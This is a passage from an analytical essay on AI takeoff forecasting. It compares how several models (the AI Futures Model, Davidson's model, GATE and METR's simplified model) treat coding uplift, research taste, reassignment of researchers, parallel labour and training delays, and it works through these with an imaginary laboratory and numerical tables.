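| Other parameters, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |

One of the two causes of the two-year delay is the mistake of ignoring diminishing returns, which Lifland described to AXRP. With β at 0.315, diminishing returns cancel the benefit of doubling research effort by the time software is nine times as efficient.

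The other cause is how the speedup from AI grows on the way to the milestone. Under the old model's exponential rule, a multiplier rising from 1.1 to 5 would pass 2.3 halfway there. In the new equations, automating coding alone doubles the speed of progress only when about 95% of coding tasks are automated. The AI Futures Project attributes half of this difference to the bug that Lifland and Jurkovic later corrected. The rest comes from the old interpolation rule, which predicted larger speedups from early automation even when the code applied it correctly.

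The breakdown lists experiment compute separately, but it also helps explain why early speedups are small. In the worked case, the square root and the shortage of chips together remove most of the gain in coding labour before it can speed up software progress. Neither reduction has strong evidence behind it, so the longer forecast is not simply a correction of errors. The model had to include diminishing returns, but an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, or a higher limit on what coding can achieve, would restore part of the speedup.

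The forecasters' own views changed less than the model's forecasts did. Lifland had already distrusted the old result, which was December 2028 in a longer version of the model, and had put his median for the superhuman coder at 2030. After the change, his median for the automated coder, a somewhat easier milestone, was 2032.

### The April 2026 update

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) kept the equations and changed some of the inputs. Newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast growth in time horizons seen since 2024. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

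Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one. At a constant doubling time of four months, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The update therefore reversed part of the earlier delay by having AI reach each level of automation sooner. It did not change how much AI speeds up research at a given level.

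### The three-parameter uplift model

A weakness of this method is that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full coding automation. Kokotajlo wondered in December whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether AI would need a 100-year horizon. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, which would take more than three years at four months per doubling. Lifland also told AXRP that METR's set of test tasks was basically saturated, which makes the trend harder to follow.

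In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a method that uses coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives to people writing software. In the simplest version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

time to automated coder = d · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the present uplift, d is the doubling time of u − 1, and U is the uplift when the automated coder arrives. Kokotajlo's medians are u = 2, d = 5 months and U = 20. With these values, the automated coder arrives in 21 months, or about May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one of his numbers at a time.

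| Assumption | Months to automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift of 32 at the milestone | 25 |

The final threshold matters much less than it did with time horizons. It is 32 in the full model's median case, and Kokotajlo uses 20 because AI may do some coding tasks less efficiently than people. Today's uplift is now the larger source of uncertainty. An uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range in a METR study, but METR believed the study's estimates were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 is the average answer in an internal survey at Anthropic, whose staff may overestimate their gains.

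The growth rate also relies on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, those answers imply a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to 3.5 months because the latest model was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. However, the two survey figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one was a median among 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool and the later one was a geometric mean. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months partly reflects the opinions of other researchers, who think growth is slower.

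A reader of the August post objected that even a large uplift does not show that AI can work without people. The model's coding equation supports this objection. With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, it gives an uplift of 20 even when people still have to do 14% of coding tasks. The simple formula can therefore give the right date only if AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do improve together roughly as the full model predicts. The full model calculates U in its simulation, and the automated coder arrives only when AI alone can match the human staff.

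Coding uplift also speeds up software progress by much less than the uplift itself. With the α from the worked case, a coding uplift of 2 makes software progress about 12% faster, and the uplift of 4 from Anthropic's survey makes it 26% faster. Even an uplift of 32 in coding alone makes progress only 1.7 times as fast.

The August version can also predict when the automated coder will arrive from the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates, and the overall forecasts became slightly earlier. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason for a little more confidence, but it is limited evidence because the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards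 their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift parameters.

### Training before an improvement takes effect

In the original model, every software improvement immediately made the AI doing the research more capable. In reality, a company usually has to train a new AI system with the better algorithm before it gets that benefit. The August version explicitly simulates the training of the leading system, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

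The delay matters most when progress is fast. If a training run takes three months and software efficiency doubles once a year, the AI in use is a quarter of a doubling behind, and at Lifland's December value of m its taste is about 4% worse than it could be. If efficiency doubles every month, the AI is three doublings behind and its taste is about 40% worse. The acceleration therefore weakens as progress approaches the pace at which companies can train new systems.

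Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland as a forecaster for this update, suspects the model still omits delays of this kind. He gives a 25% chance that they would make AI take at least six months to go from full coding automation to matching top experts at nearly every cognitive task.

Another August change worked in the opposite direction. Because of early results from a research-taste evaluation by P-Zero Research, Lifland raised his estimates of both the rate at which AI's taste improves and the gap between the median researcher and the best. According to Halstead, the results showed Claude Opus 5 matching expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. The next table puts the forecasters' taste parameters into the formula for successive doublings. It keeps β at 0.315 and assumes that Lifland's December result used his earlier settings.

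| Forecaster | Rate of taste improvement | Best researcher relative to median | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

Kokotajlo's and Halstead's values produce a taste-only singularity, but Lifland's do not. All three use the same equations and similar estimates of the human range, and they disagree mostly about how fast AI's taste improves. Lifland said on AXRP that researchers had published essentially nothing on this rate, which he considered the most important number for judging whether a fast intelligence explosion is likely.

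### Disputed parameters

In a METR research note, Thomas Kwa criticizes the model's complexity. The model has 33 parameters, compared with 8 in his simplified version. One of the 33, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo's own test in December showed a smaller but still large effect, with constant growth delaying the arrival by five years, to 2034.

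Lifland expects doublings to get easier because AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so its time horizon must become infinite at some point. He accepts that this does not settle how soon the trend will bend, and he set the parameter mostly by judging how much harder very long tasks are than short ones. The uplift method makes the forecast less dependent on this judgement, but the AI Futures Project still gives time horizons some weight.

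Kwa's simplified model reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. He takes this as a sign that the AI Futures Model's broad conclusions about timing hold in a simpler model. But his model leaves out superhuman research taste and cannot be used to test the forecasts for what happens after full automation.

He also finds the 105% ceiling on coding automation somewhat arbitrary. With it, AI finishes automating coding at the point where an otherwise identical curve with a 100% ceiling would reach only 95%. The AI Futures Project replies that with a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always be better than AI at some important coding tasks, which it considers unrealistic. This justifies a ceiling above 100%, but not the choice of 105% over, say, 101%. A 101% ceiling would delay the automated coder.

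The models also differ in how easily coding labour can make up for a shortage of compute. The AI Futures Model sets ρ at −0.155, which is close to zero, and its developers consider zero plausible. METR's note uses zero, so enough of either input can raise progress to any level. When Kwa asked why the AI Futures Model did not do the same, Lifland answered that unlimited compute with a fixed number of researchers would then make progress infinitely fast. Kwa does not find that so implausible, and adds that the ratio of labour to compute changes too little during the forecast for the choice to matter much.

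The worked case supports him on the second point. Setting ρ to zero raises the multiplier only from 1.40 to 1.43 when 80% of coding is automated, and from 2.7 to 3.3 when 99% is automated with unlimited AI labour on those tasks. The two assumptions give very different answers only when coding labour becomes far more abundant than that.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the opposite assumption, that experiment compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve. It does so partly because chips may be the main bottleneck and partly because the resulting equations are simple. Under this assumption, AI coders would have no effect on progress, so the multiplier in the worked case would be 1. This corresponds to an α of 1 in the AI Futures Model.

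The model treats the company's research taste as a simple average of its researchers' taste, but a few exceptional researchers may set the direction for everyone else and so have more influence than an average gives them. The developers planned to try another way of combining individual researchers' taste but ran out of time. The model also keeps human taste constant, although AI that already helps with experiments could give human researchers more practice and improve their judgement.

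It is also uncertain whether the scale continues far beyond human ability. Extending it to an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would make that AI's choices about 50 times as valuable. A survey with 12 responses suggests that each standard deviation adds roughly the same percentage within the human range. Above that range, the model reduces the gains as taste approaches an assumed limit, but no survey of human researchers can show where that limit is.

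## One research process under different assumptions about speed, copies and reassignment

The four models differ in so many ways that comparing their forecasts cannot show how much any one assumption matters. This section therefore uses an imaginary laboratory, where one assumption can change while everything else stays the same. The figures were calculated for this example and are not results from the models or their developers.

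The laboratory has 100 researchers and 100 equally important tasks, with one researcher on each. A project goes through all the tasks in order, spending a day on each, so it takes 100 days. Once AI can do a task, it supplies 30 times as much labour as the researcher did. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same factor for speed in their definition of a superhuman coder. The example leaves out chip shortages and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so all the multipliers are too high, and the differences between them matter more than their size.

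### How fast the AI works

Suppose that the extra labour all comes as speed, so AI finishes a task in a thirtieth of a day. The laboratory works on one project at a time, and researchers who lose their tasks to AI have nothing else to do. Amdahl's law then gives these speedups:

| Automated share | AI at 30 times human speed | Infinitely fast AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 5 |
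| 90% | 7.7 | 10 |
| 95% | 12.2 | 20 |
| 99% | 23.3 | 100 |
| 100% | 30 | No limit |

When AI can do half the tasks, its speed hardly matters, because people's work takes up 50 of the project's 52 days. At 90%, people need ten days and AI needs three. The two parts take equally long when AI can do about 97% of the tasks, and the speedup is then 15.5, compared with 31 if AI were infinitely fast. This break-even share rises with AI's speed, from 91% at 10 times human speed to 99% at 100 times.

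The largest difference comes with the last task. If AI is infinitely fast, automating that task cuts the project from one day to nothing, so the speedup becomes infinite. AI at 30 times human speed still needs 3.3 days for its 100 tasks, so the speedup only rises from 23 to 30. Even at this finite speed, automating later tasks adds more than automating earlier ones. Going from 90% to 91% automation raises the speedup by 8%, while going from 99% to 100% raises it by 29%.

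METR's simplified model, which assumes that AI never holds up a task it can do, avoids an infinite result in another way, by having the automated share approach 100% without reaching it. The simulations stop at 99.9999%, where the formula 1/(1 − f) gives a millionfold increase in labour, compared with 30-fold in the imaginary laboratory.

METR justifies the assumption by saying that AI will work either much faster than people or somewhat faster in many copies. In most of its simulations, software becomes at least 1,000 times as efficient by 2035, so AI could supply far more than 30 times the human labour by the time the limit matters. This is a good defence if progress depends on the total amount of labour, but a weaker one if a project's steps have to happen in order, because extra copies shorten a step only if they can divide it between them.

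Keeping AI's speed at 30 times human speed throughout is also a simplification. In the AI Futures Model, AI is only modestly productive at a task at first, then improves. Suppose AI works at 3 times human speed when it can do half the tasks, 10 times at 80%, 30 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Research then speeds up by factors of 1.5, 3.6, 7.7 and 50. More of the gain comes late than in the table because AI's speed increases along with its share of the work.

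AI may also be much better at some tasks than others, in which case its average speed can overstate how much it helps. In *GATE*, the computing power needed to replace a person rises steeply with the difficulty of the task. If AI in the laboratory worked 55 times as fast as people on half its tasks and 5 times as fast on the other half, its average speed would still be 30 times theirs. But with 90% of the work automated, the speedup would fall from 7.7 to 5.0, because the slower half of AI's tasks would take nine days.

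### Where the displaced researchers go

At a share of 90%, AI has taken over the tasks of 90 researchers. The calculation so far leaves them idle. The CES function shows what they could add if they moved to the ten remaining tasks. With ρ at −1, it becomes:

research output = 1 / (f/a + (1 − f)/h)

As before, a is the work on each automated task and h is the work on each remaining task, both relative to the time before automation. In the laboratory, a is 30. If nobody moves, each remaining task still has one person, so h is 1:

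output without reassignment = 1 / (f/30 + (1 − f))

This is Amdahl's law. If everyone moves, all 100 researchers share the remaining tasks. Each of those tasks then has 1/(1 − f) people, and putting that number in place of h gives:

output with reassignment = 1 / (f/30 + (1 − f)²)

The project timetable gives the same answer. With 90% of tasks automated, each remaining task has ten people. If they finish it in a tenth of a day, the ten remaining tasks take one day instead of ten. The automated tasks still take three days, so the project takes four days and the multiplier is 25.

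This formula stops being the best choice at a share of about 97%. At that point, each remaining task has 30 people, who do as much work as the AI does on each of its tasks. Concentrating people any further would waste labour, so some should go back to the automated tasks and work beside the AI. That helps if human and machine work on the same task simply add up, as they do in Jones and Tonetti's model once each is weighted by its productivity. The best plan is then to put the same amount of work on every task. The laboratory has 30f units of AI labour and 1 unit of human labour, measured relative to its original staff, so:

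output with reassignment above 97% = 30f + 1

This gives 30.7 at a share of 99% and 31 at full automation.

Most laboratories run many projects at once, which changes the result. Suppose this one always has 100 projects under way, one at each task, so that one finishes every day. After AI takes over 90 tasks, each project takes 13 days instead of 100, but the laboratory still finishes one a day because each remaining researcher can handle only one a day. This is the case of perfect complements in the CES function. If the displaced researchers move to the ten remaining tasks, each of those tasks can handle ten projects a day, so output rises tenfold.

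| Automated share | One project at a time (ρ = −1), nobody moves | One project at a time (ρ = −1), everyone moves | Many projects (perfect complements), nobody moves | Many projects (perfect complements), everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 3.75 | 1 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 15 | 1 | 5 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 25 | 1 | 10 |
| 95% | 12.2 | 29.3 | 1 | 20 |
| 99% | 23.3 | 30.7 | 1 | 30.7 |
| 100% | 30 | 31 | 30 | 31 |

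With one project at a time, reassignment makes most of the gain come earlier in automation. The multiplier quadruples between 50% and 80%, then rises by only 6% between 95% and 100%. It levels off because AI supplies only 30 times the old labour, not because of reassignment. If AI were infinitely fast, the multiplier would be 1/(1 − f)², which is 100 at a share of 90% and 10,000 at 99%. Free reassignment therefore makes the last stage of automation add less to the multiplier if AI's labour is limited, and more if it is not.

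Output changes most abruptly under perfect complements without reassignment. It stays flat until AI takes over the last human task, then jumps 30-fold. This is also the least realistic case, since it assumes that 99 displaced researchers stay idle while one colleague does the last human task. If they can help with the remaining human tasks, output rises in proportion to 1/(1 − f), where f is the automated share, until f reaches about 97%.

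METR describes its 1/(1 − f) rule as Amdahl's law with very fast AI, but its equations also assume that all the people move to the remaining tasks and that no task can substitute for another. If programmers could not do the remaining work, the same fast AI would add nothing to the output of a laboratory with many projects before full automation.

METR's equations also fix the total amount of AI labour and divide it among the automated tasks, rather than giving each task a fixed amount. This makes little difference once most tasks are automated. If the imaginary laboratory had AI labour equal to 30 times its whole staff, the multiplier with reassignment would be 27 instead of 25 at 90% automation.

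### Partial reassignment

Real laboratories probably fall between free movement of displaced workers and no movement at all. *GATE* allows only these two extremes, and describes the first as a relatively aggressive assumption and the second as the worst case. It leaves out intermediate cases because they are hard to solve. Where a displaced worker should retrain depends on which tasks AI will take over next, so decisions about workers and about AI investment affect each other.

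The effect of reassignment is easier to calculate at a single moment. At a share of 90%, with one project at a time, the laboratory's multiplier is 7.7 if nobody moves. It rises to 12.1 if nine of the 90 displaced researchers move, and to 20.8 if 45 do. The early moves help most because so few people work on the remaining tasks that nine more nearly double their number. The multiplier is also 20.8 if all 90 move but are only half as productive as the people already there. A laboratory could therefore get much of the benefit even if most of its programmers were mediocre at planning experiments.

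However, reassignment helps only where a shortage of people causes the delay. If the remaining ten days are spent waiting for experiments to run, adding researchers won't shorten them, and the multiplier stays at 7.7. Davidson's model accounts for this with a fixed share for experiment compute. The laboratory's multiplier of 25 therefore applies only to human work.

Reassignment also makes the multiplier less sensitive to ρ. The next table shows the multiplier at an automated share of 90% for several values of ρ. Davidson uses −0.5 for research tasks, and the AI Futures Model uses −2 for coding tasks.

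| Substitution parameter ρ | Nobody moves | Everyone moves |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 14.3 | 26.0 |
| −1 | 7.7 | 25 |
| −2 | 3.1 | 22.4 |
| Perfect complements | 1 | 10 |

If nobody is reassigned, automated tasks get 30 times as much work as the others, so the multiplier depends heavily on how well one kind of task can substitute for the other. If everyone is reassigned, automated tasks get only three times as much, and changing ρ from −0.5 to −2 lowers the multiplier by about a seventh. The difference between Davidson's value of ρ and the AI Futures Model's would therefore have little effect in this laboratory, but it becomes important again when AI labour is far more plentiful.

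Whether people can move between tasks also determines which kind of AI progress helps most. *GATE* separates the range of tasks AI can do (the "extensive margin") from the amount of AI labour used on each one (the "intensive margin"). Suppose the laboratory has automated 90% of its tasks and can either raise the share to 95% or double the AI labour on each automated task. If nobody can move, raising the share gives a multiplier of 12.2 and doubling the labour gives 8.7. If everyone can move, raising the share gives 29 and doubling the labour gives 40. A model that allows free reassignment will therefore show larger benefits from cheaper or faster AI than from AI that can do new things, and a model without reassignment will show the reverse.

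### Faster workers and more workers

The multipliers so far are based on the assumption that every unit of labour is equally useful, however many people or AI copies work at once. The next table applies a parallelization exponent (λ) of 0.4 to the laboratory's results with one project at a time.

| Automated share | AI at 30 times human labour, nobody moves | AI at 30 times human labour, everyone moves | Infinitely fast AI, nobody moves |
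|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 3.5 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| 100% | 3.9 | 3.9 | No limit |

The exponent makes all the multipliers much smaller, but they rise at the same automated shares as before. Without the exponent or reassignment, the multiplier goes from 1 to 30. Its halfway point in proportional terms is about 5.5, because going from 1 to 5.5 and from 5.5 to 30 are both increases of about 5.5 times. The laboratory reaches that point at an automated share of 85%, or 60% if everyone moves. With the exponent, the multiplier goes from 1 to 3.9, and the laboratory reaches the halfway point, about 2, at exactly the same shares.

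This happens because raising a number to the power 0.4 multiplies its logarithm by 0.4, so every proportional increase shrinks in the same way, whether it comes early or late. The last column still ends at infinity, since infinity raised to the power 0.4 is infinity. But the exponent can change how the acceleration looks over calendar time, because slower progress delays the automation of the next tasks.

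The rise stays in the same place only if the exponent applies equally to all research labour. If the AI's extra labour comes purely as speed, only the human tasks are crowded, because ten people now do what one used to do. With the exponent applied only to those tasks, the ten people work 2.5 times as fast as one person, rather than ten times. A project at a 90% share then takes three days of AI work and four days of human work, which gives a multiplier of 14.3.

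The same rule gives 2.5 at a share of 50%, 7.6 at 80% and 21.4 at 95%. These results lie between those for no reassignment and free reassignment, and the halfway point moves to 73%. Where a model applies the exponent can therefore affect when the gains occur as well as how large they are.

It makes sense to treat speed and numbers differently because more workers can't always replace a faster one. A worker who is 30 times as fast can do 30 people's jobs one after another in the same time, so speed can always replace numbers. But suppose a researcher is trying to find out why a training run keeps failing, and each attempt depends on what the previous one revealed. At one attempt a day, 30 attempts take a month. One AI working 30 times as fast could finish them in a day if the tests ran fast enough. Thirty copies at human speed would all make a first attempt on the same day, and many would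 probably try the same thing.

The repeated attempts would be mostly worthless, as Trammell points out about duplicated research in general, so the exponent for speed should be at least as high as the one for the number of researchers. The speed exponent will usually still be below 1, because faster researchers don't make experiments run faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates, which include a shortage of chips, imply exponents of 0.57 for speed and 0.32 for number. At full automation, the laboratory would therefore make progress 7 times as fast if its 30-fold increase in labour came entirely from speed, 3 times as fast if it came entirely from extra copies, and 4.5 times as fast if it were split evenly between the two. A single exponent of 0.4 gives 3.9 times in all three cases.

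It isn't always clear whether AI provides faster labour or more parallel labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland define speed by how quickly AI completes a task, not by how quickly it thinks or writes. They project that the leading company in their scenario could run 200,000 AI researchers, which they treat as equivalent to 50,000 working at 30 times human speed. If both descriptions represent the same total labour, each copy works at 7.5 times human speed, and four copies have to divide a task perfectly to complete it 30 times as fast. If the number of copies is instead raised to an exponent of 0.32, four copies would reach only about 12 times human speed. The speed of 30 may therefore include some parallel work that their later estimates would discount.

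The choice of hardware also lets a company trade number of copies for speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect most copies to produce about 400 tokens, or fragments of text, per second. Specialized chips might run fewer copies at up to 2,000 tokens per second. A company could use the fastest copies for work that must be done in sequence and the rest for work that divides easily. A model that counts only total labour cannot show any benefit from assigning work this way.

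The discount also affects which input seems to hold research back. In METR's average simulation, computing power per human or AI worker falls over time, which suggests a growing shortage of chips. But once the exponents discount the extra workers, growth in computing power adds more to research than growth in labour does. This result depends on METR's assumed exponents, which discount labour heavily. If more of the AI labour came from faster workers rather than more of them, labour would contribute more and the shortage of chips would be more serious.

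### How the four models make these choices

Davidson's model is closest to the laboratory in which everyone is reassigned, although it usually has far more than 30 times as much AI labour as human labour. The model does not track how long a task takes, so a late rise in its multiplier comes from plentiful AI labour and the growing share of tasks that AI can do, not from a delay at any step.

Davidson's model divides AI research into many tasks, whereas the tasks in the published version of *GATE* are those of the whole economy. *GATE*'s setting for displaced workers therefore cannot change which column of the table applies to an AI laboratory. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's introduction to its model, describes both models as dividing AI research into many tasks, which is accurate only for Davidson's.

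Kokotajlo and Lifland's supplement to *AI 2027* doesn't model the share of research that is automated, so it cannot show whether the multiplier rises mostly between 50% and 80% automation or in the last few percent.

The AI Futures Model falls between the laboratory case where people move freely between tasks and the one where nobody moves. In the model, people move freely within coding but not from coding to choosing experiments, so for research as a whole it is closer to the case where nobody moves. This restriction and the shortage of experiment compute help explain why automating coding has such a small effect on research in the model. A laboratory that could turn good programmers into good research planners would gain more than the model predicts.

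None of the four models combines an automated share of research, a separate speed for AI workers and the reassignment of researchers.

| Model | Speed of AI workers | Discount for parallel work | Reassignment of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model | No separate speed, apart from a one-off productivity bonus | One exponent for all research input | Immediate, to any remaining research task |
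| *GATE* | No such choice | One exponent for research spending | No such choice within research; free or none across the economy |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's *AI 2027* supplement | Fixed at 30 times the best human's speed | Separate estimates for speed and copies | No such choice; any effect is part of the estimated multiplier |
| AI Futures Model | No separate speed; AI labour per chip rises as AI improves | One exponent for all coding labour | Immediate between coding tasks; none from coding to choosing experiments |

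## When the acceleration looks abrupt over time

A multiplier of 25 at an automated share of 90% describes how fast research runs at that point, but not how soon a laboratory reaches that share or how quickly it moves beyond it. Forecasters who disagree about whether takeoff will be gradual or rapid often mean different things by those terms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers define the question differently. Its own account of gradual takeoff combines continuous, observable improvement with a transition that lasts for years, although neither implies the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with Mount Everest, whose face is very steep even though it is continuous and each spot is barely higher than the one a millimetre away.

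"Abrupt" can mean at least three things. The progress multiplier can rise steeply as the automated share rises, or it can rise steeply over calendar time. The time between two levels of capability can also be short, regardless of how the multiplier changes in between.

AI can move quickly from one capability level to the next without speeding up research. If two levels are half an order of magnitude of effective compute apart, and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the transition takes six months even if AI gives researchers no help. The speedup can also be abrupt without shortening the transition. In a laboratory that runs many projects at once and leaves its displaced researchers idle, the speedup multiplier stays at 1 until AI takes over the last task, then jumps to 30, so the transition takes as long as it would have without AI's help.

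### Adding a calendar to the laboratory

To put the imaginary laboratory on a calendar, suppose that AI can do none of its tasks at first and all of them once effective compute has grown by four powers of ten. The automated share rises evenly in between, by 25 percentage points per power of ten. Effective compute grows by one power of ten a year, half from extra chips and half from better software. AI speeds up only the software half, so with M(f) for the multiplier at share f:

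growth of effective compute = 0.5 + 0.5 · M(f) powers of ten a year

The time needed for each small step is the size of the step divided by the speed at that point. Adding up the steps over a gap of G powers of ten gives:

time to cross the gap = G · ∫ df / (0.5 + 0.5 · M(f)), from f = 0 to f = 1

At the start, automating another 1% of tasks takes 15 days. If AI works at 30 times human speed and nobody is reassigned, the same step takes 10 days when 50% of tasks are automated, about three days at 90%, and just over one day at 99%. The table gives the totals in years, with and without a parallelization exponent (λ) of 0.4.

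| Rule for the multiplier | First half of tasks | Second half of tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives no help | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Nobody moves (Amdahl's law) | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Everyone moves | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Nobody moves, λ = 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Everyone moves, λ = 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

As before, the calculation leaves out chip shortages and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so the real savings would be smaller.

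Most of the transition is spent on the early tasks, when AI helps least, so the final multiplier has little effect on how long the transition takes. Infinitely fast AI would raise that multiplier from 30 to infinity but shorten the transition by only about a month, whether or not people move to other tasks. By the time AI's speed makes a large difference, the laboratory has only a few weeks of work left.

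Reassignment matters much more because it lets automation speed up research earlier. It saves almost nine months, even though it makes the multiplier level off as the share approaches 100%. The next table shows how long each doubling of the multiplier takes without the parallelization exponent.

| Rise in the multiplier | Nobody moves | Everyone moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 21 months | 12 months |
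| 2 to 4 | 6.7 months | 5.6 months |
| 4 to 8 | 2.0 months | 2.4 months |
| 8 to 16 | 16 days | 32 days |

So the laboratory that reassigns its staff completes the transition sooner, even though its speedup rises less abruptly at the end, whether plotted against the automated share or against time. Someone who saw only the last few months of each transition would probably think the other laboratory had the faster takeoff.

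The parallelization exponent, λ, spreads the multiplier's rise over time. With λ at 0.4 and nobody reassigned, the multiplier takes three years to reach 2 and another four months to reach its final value of 3.9. In this case, AI's help shortens the original four years by about eight months.

### Which tasks AI learns early

The example assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same share of tasks, as *GATE* does. In Davidson's model, later increases automate a larger share. The AI Futures Project calibrates the shape of the automation curve for coding. Automation may happen more or less "all at once" as AI improves, or AI may master most tasks and still be unable to do a long tail of others well.

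Two simple curves for the automated share show the effect on the laboratory when nobody is reassigned. Let z be the fraction of the four powers of ten that AI has crossed. If the automated share is z², most automation comes late. If it is 1 − (1 − z)², most comes early and the rest follows slowly.

| When automation comes | From the first task to the last | From 20% of tasks to the last |
|---|---|---|
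| Late (z²) | 3.1 years | 1.3 years |
| Evenly | 2.5 years | 1.8 years |
| Early, with a long tail | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |

Late automation produces the longest of the three transitions when measured from the first task, because AI gives little help for most of that time. It produces the shortest when measured from 20%, where Davidson starts counting. Both columns measure the same underlying process.

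Published intervals should therefore be given with their start and end points. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) quotes an estimate of 1.5 years from the AI Futures Project, half of Davidson's median. But that interval starts when AI has fully automated software engineering and ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so the difference is very weak evidence about which forecast is more abrupt.

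### The size of the gap

All else being equal, the time to cross the FLOP gap is proportional to the gap's size in powers of ten. The laboratory takes 0.63 years to cross each power of ten if nobody moves and 0.45 years if everyone does. Davidson considers gaps of one to eight powers of ten plausible, so the crossing takes 0.6 to 5.1 years in the first case and 0.5 to 3.6 years in the second.

The size of the gap doesn't affect the multiplier at a given automated share, so two forecasters could agree on how automated share converts to speedup and still disagree by years about takeoff. If the gap is a factor of ten, even a laboratory with no help from AI would cross it in a year.

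### Delays before an improvement takes effect

So far, better software has improved the laboratory's AI researchers immediately. In practice, a company usually has to train a new system first, as the August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model assumes. A simple way to include this is to let the speed of research depend on the AI that was possible some time earlier. If the delay is T:

growth of effective compute at time t = 0.5 + 0.5 · M(share at time t − T)

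The crossing now ends when the laboratory has the algorithms and chips to train an AI that can do every task. The table shows how many years the crossing takes.

| Delay | Gap of one power, nobody moves | Gap of one power, everyone moves | Gap of four powers, nobody moves | Gap of four powers, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.45 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 months | 0.85 | 0.75 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
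| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Over their plausible ranges, the gap affects the length of the transition more than the delay does. Even a full year of delay lengthens the four-power transition less than doubling the gap would. A delay can at most cancel the help from AI, so that the laboratory again takes four years, while a wider gap can lengthen the transition without limit. The exception is a small gap with strong feedback. With a gap of one power and everyone reassigned, a three-month delay makes the transition about 65% longer, and a one-year delay removes the feedback altogether.

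Delays also make the final acceleration less abrupt. With a gap of four powers, a one-year delay and nobody reassigned, the AI in use can do only 63% of the tasks when the laboratory becomes able to automate the last one. The multiplier is then 2.6 instead of 30, and it takes another year to reach 30. Without the delay, the same rise from 2.6 to 30 takes six months.

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, is a similar analysis of the period after full automation. It starts from an estimate that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which the AI developer uses to halve the length of training runs instead of making AI more capable, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining slows the most explosive scenarios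 most. If a single doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise that to two.

A spreadsheet in the same note gives a much larger effect. It starts with a 100-day training run when software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Retraining then stretches the explosion from about 5 months to 16. Forethought attributes the difference to timing. The 20% figure assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research accelerates, while the spreadsheet assumes that full automation arrives before they have done so. But the version with retraining also moves half the computing power from research to training, so part of the threefold slowdown comes from having less computing power for research rather than from waiting. The note describes itself as rough, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size: a training delay slows the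 explosion more when automation comes more suddenly.

### Can the curve become vertical?

In the most abrupt case, AI capability reaches infinity at a definite date. Many takeoff models can produce this result because they make the rate of progress proportional to a power of capability, and any power above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this infinity depends on treating the feedback as instantaneous.

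Ord compares AI that helps to build its successor to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time it takes to travel between them. AI also improves in steps, but these may last for months. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of steps fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the curve can't become vertical. If each step took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into twice the length of the first.

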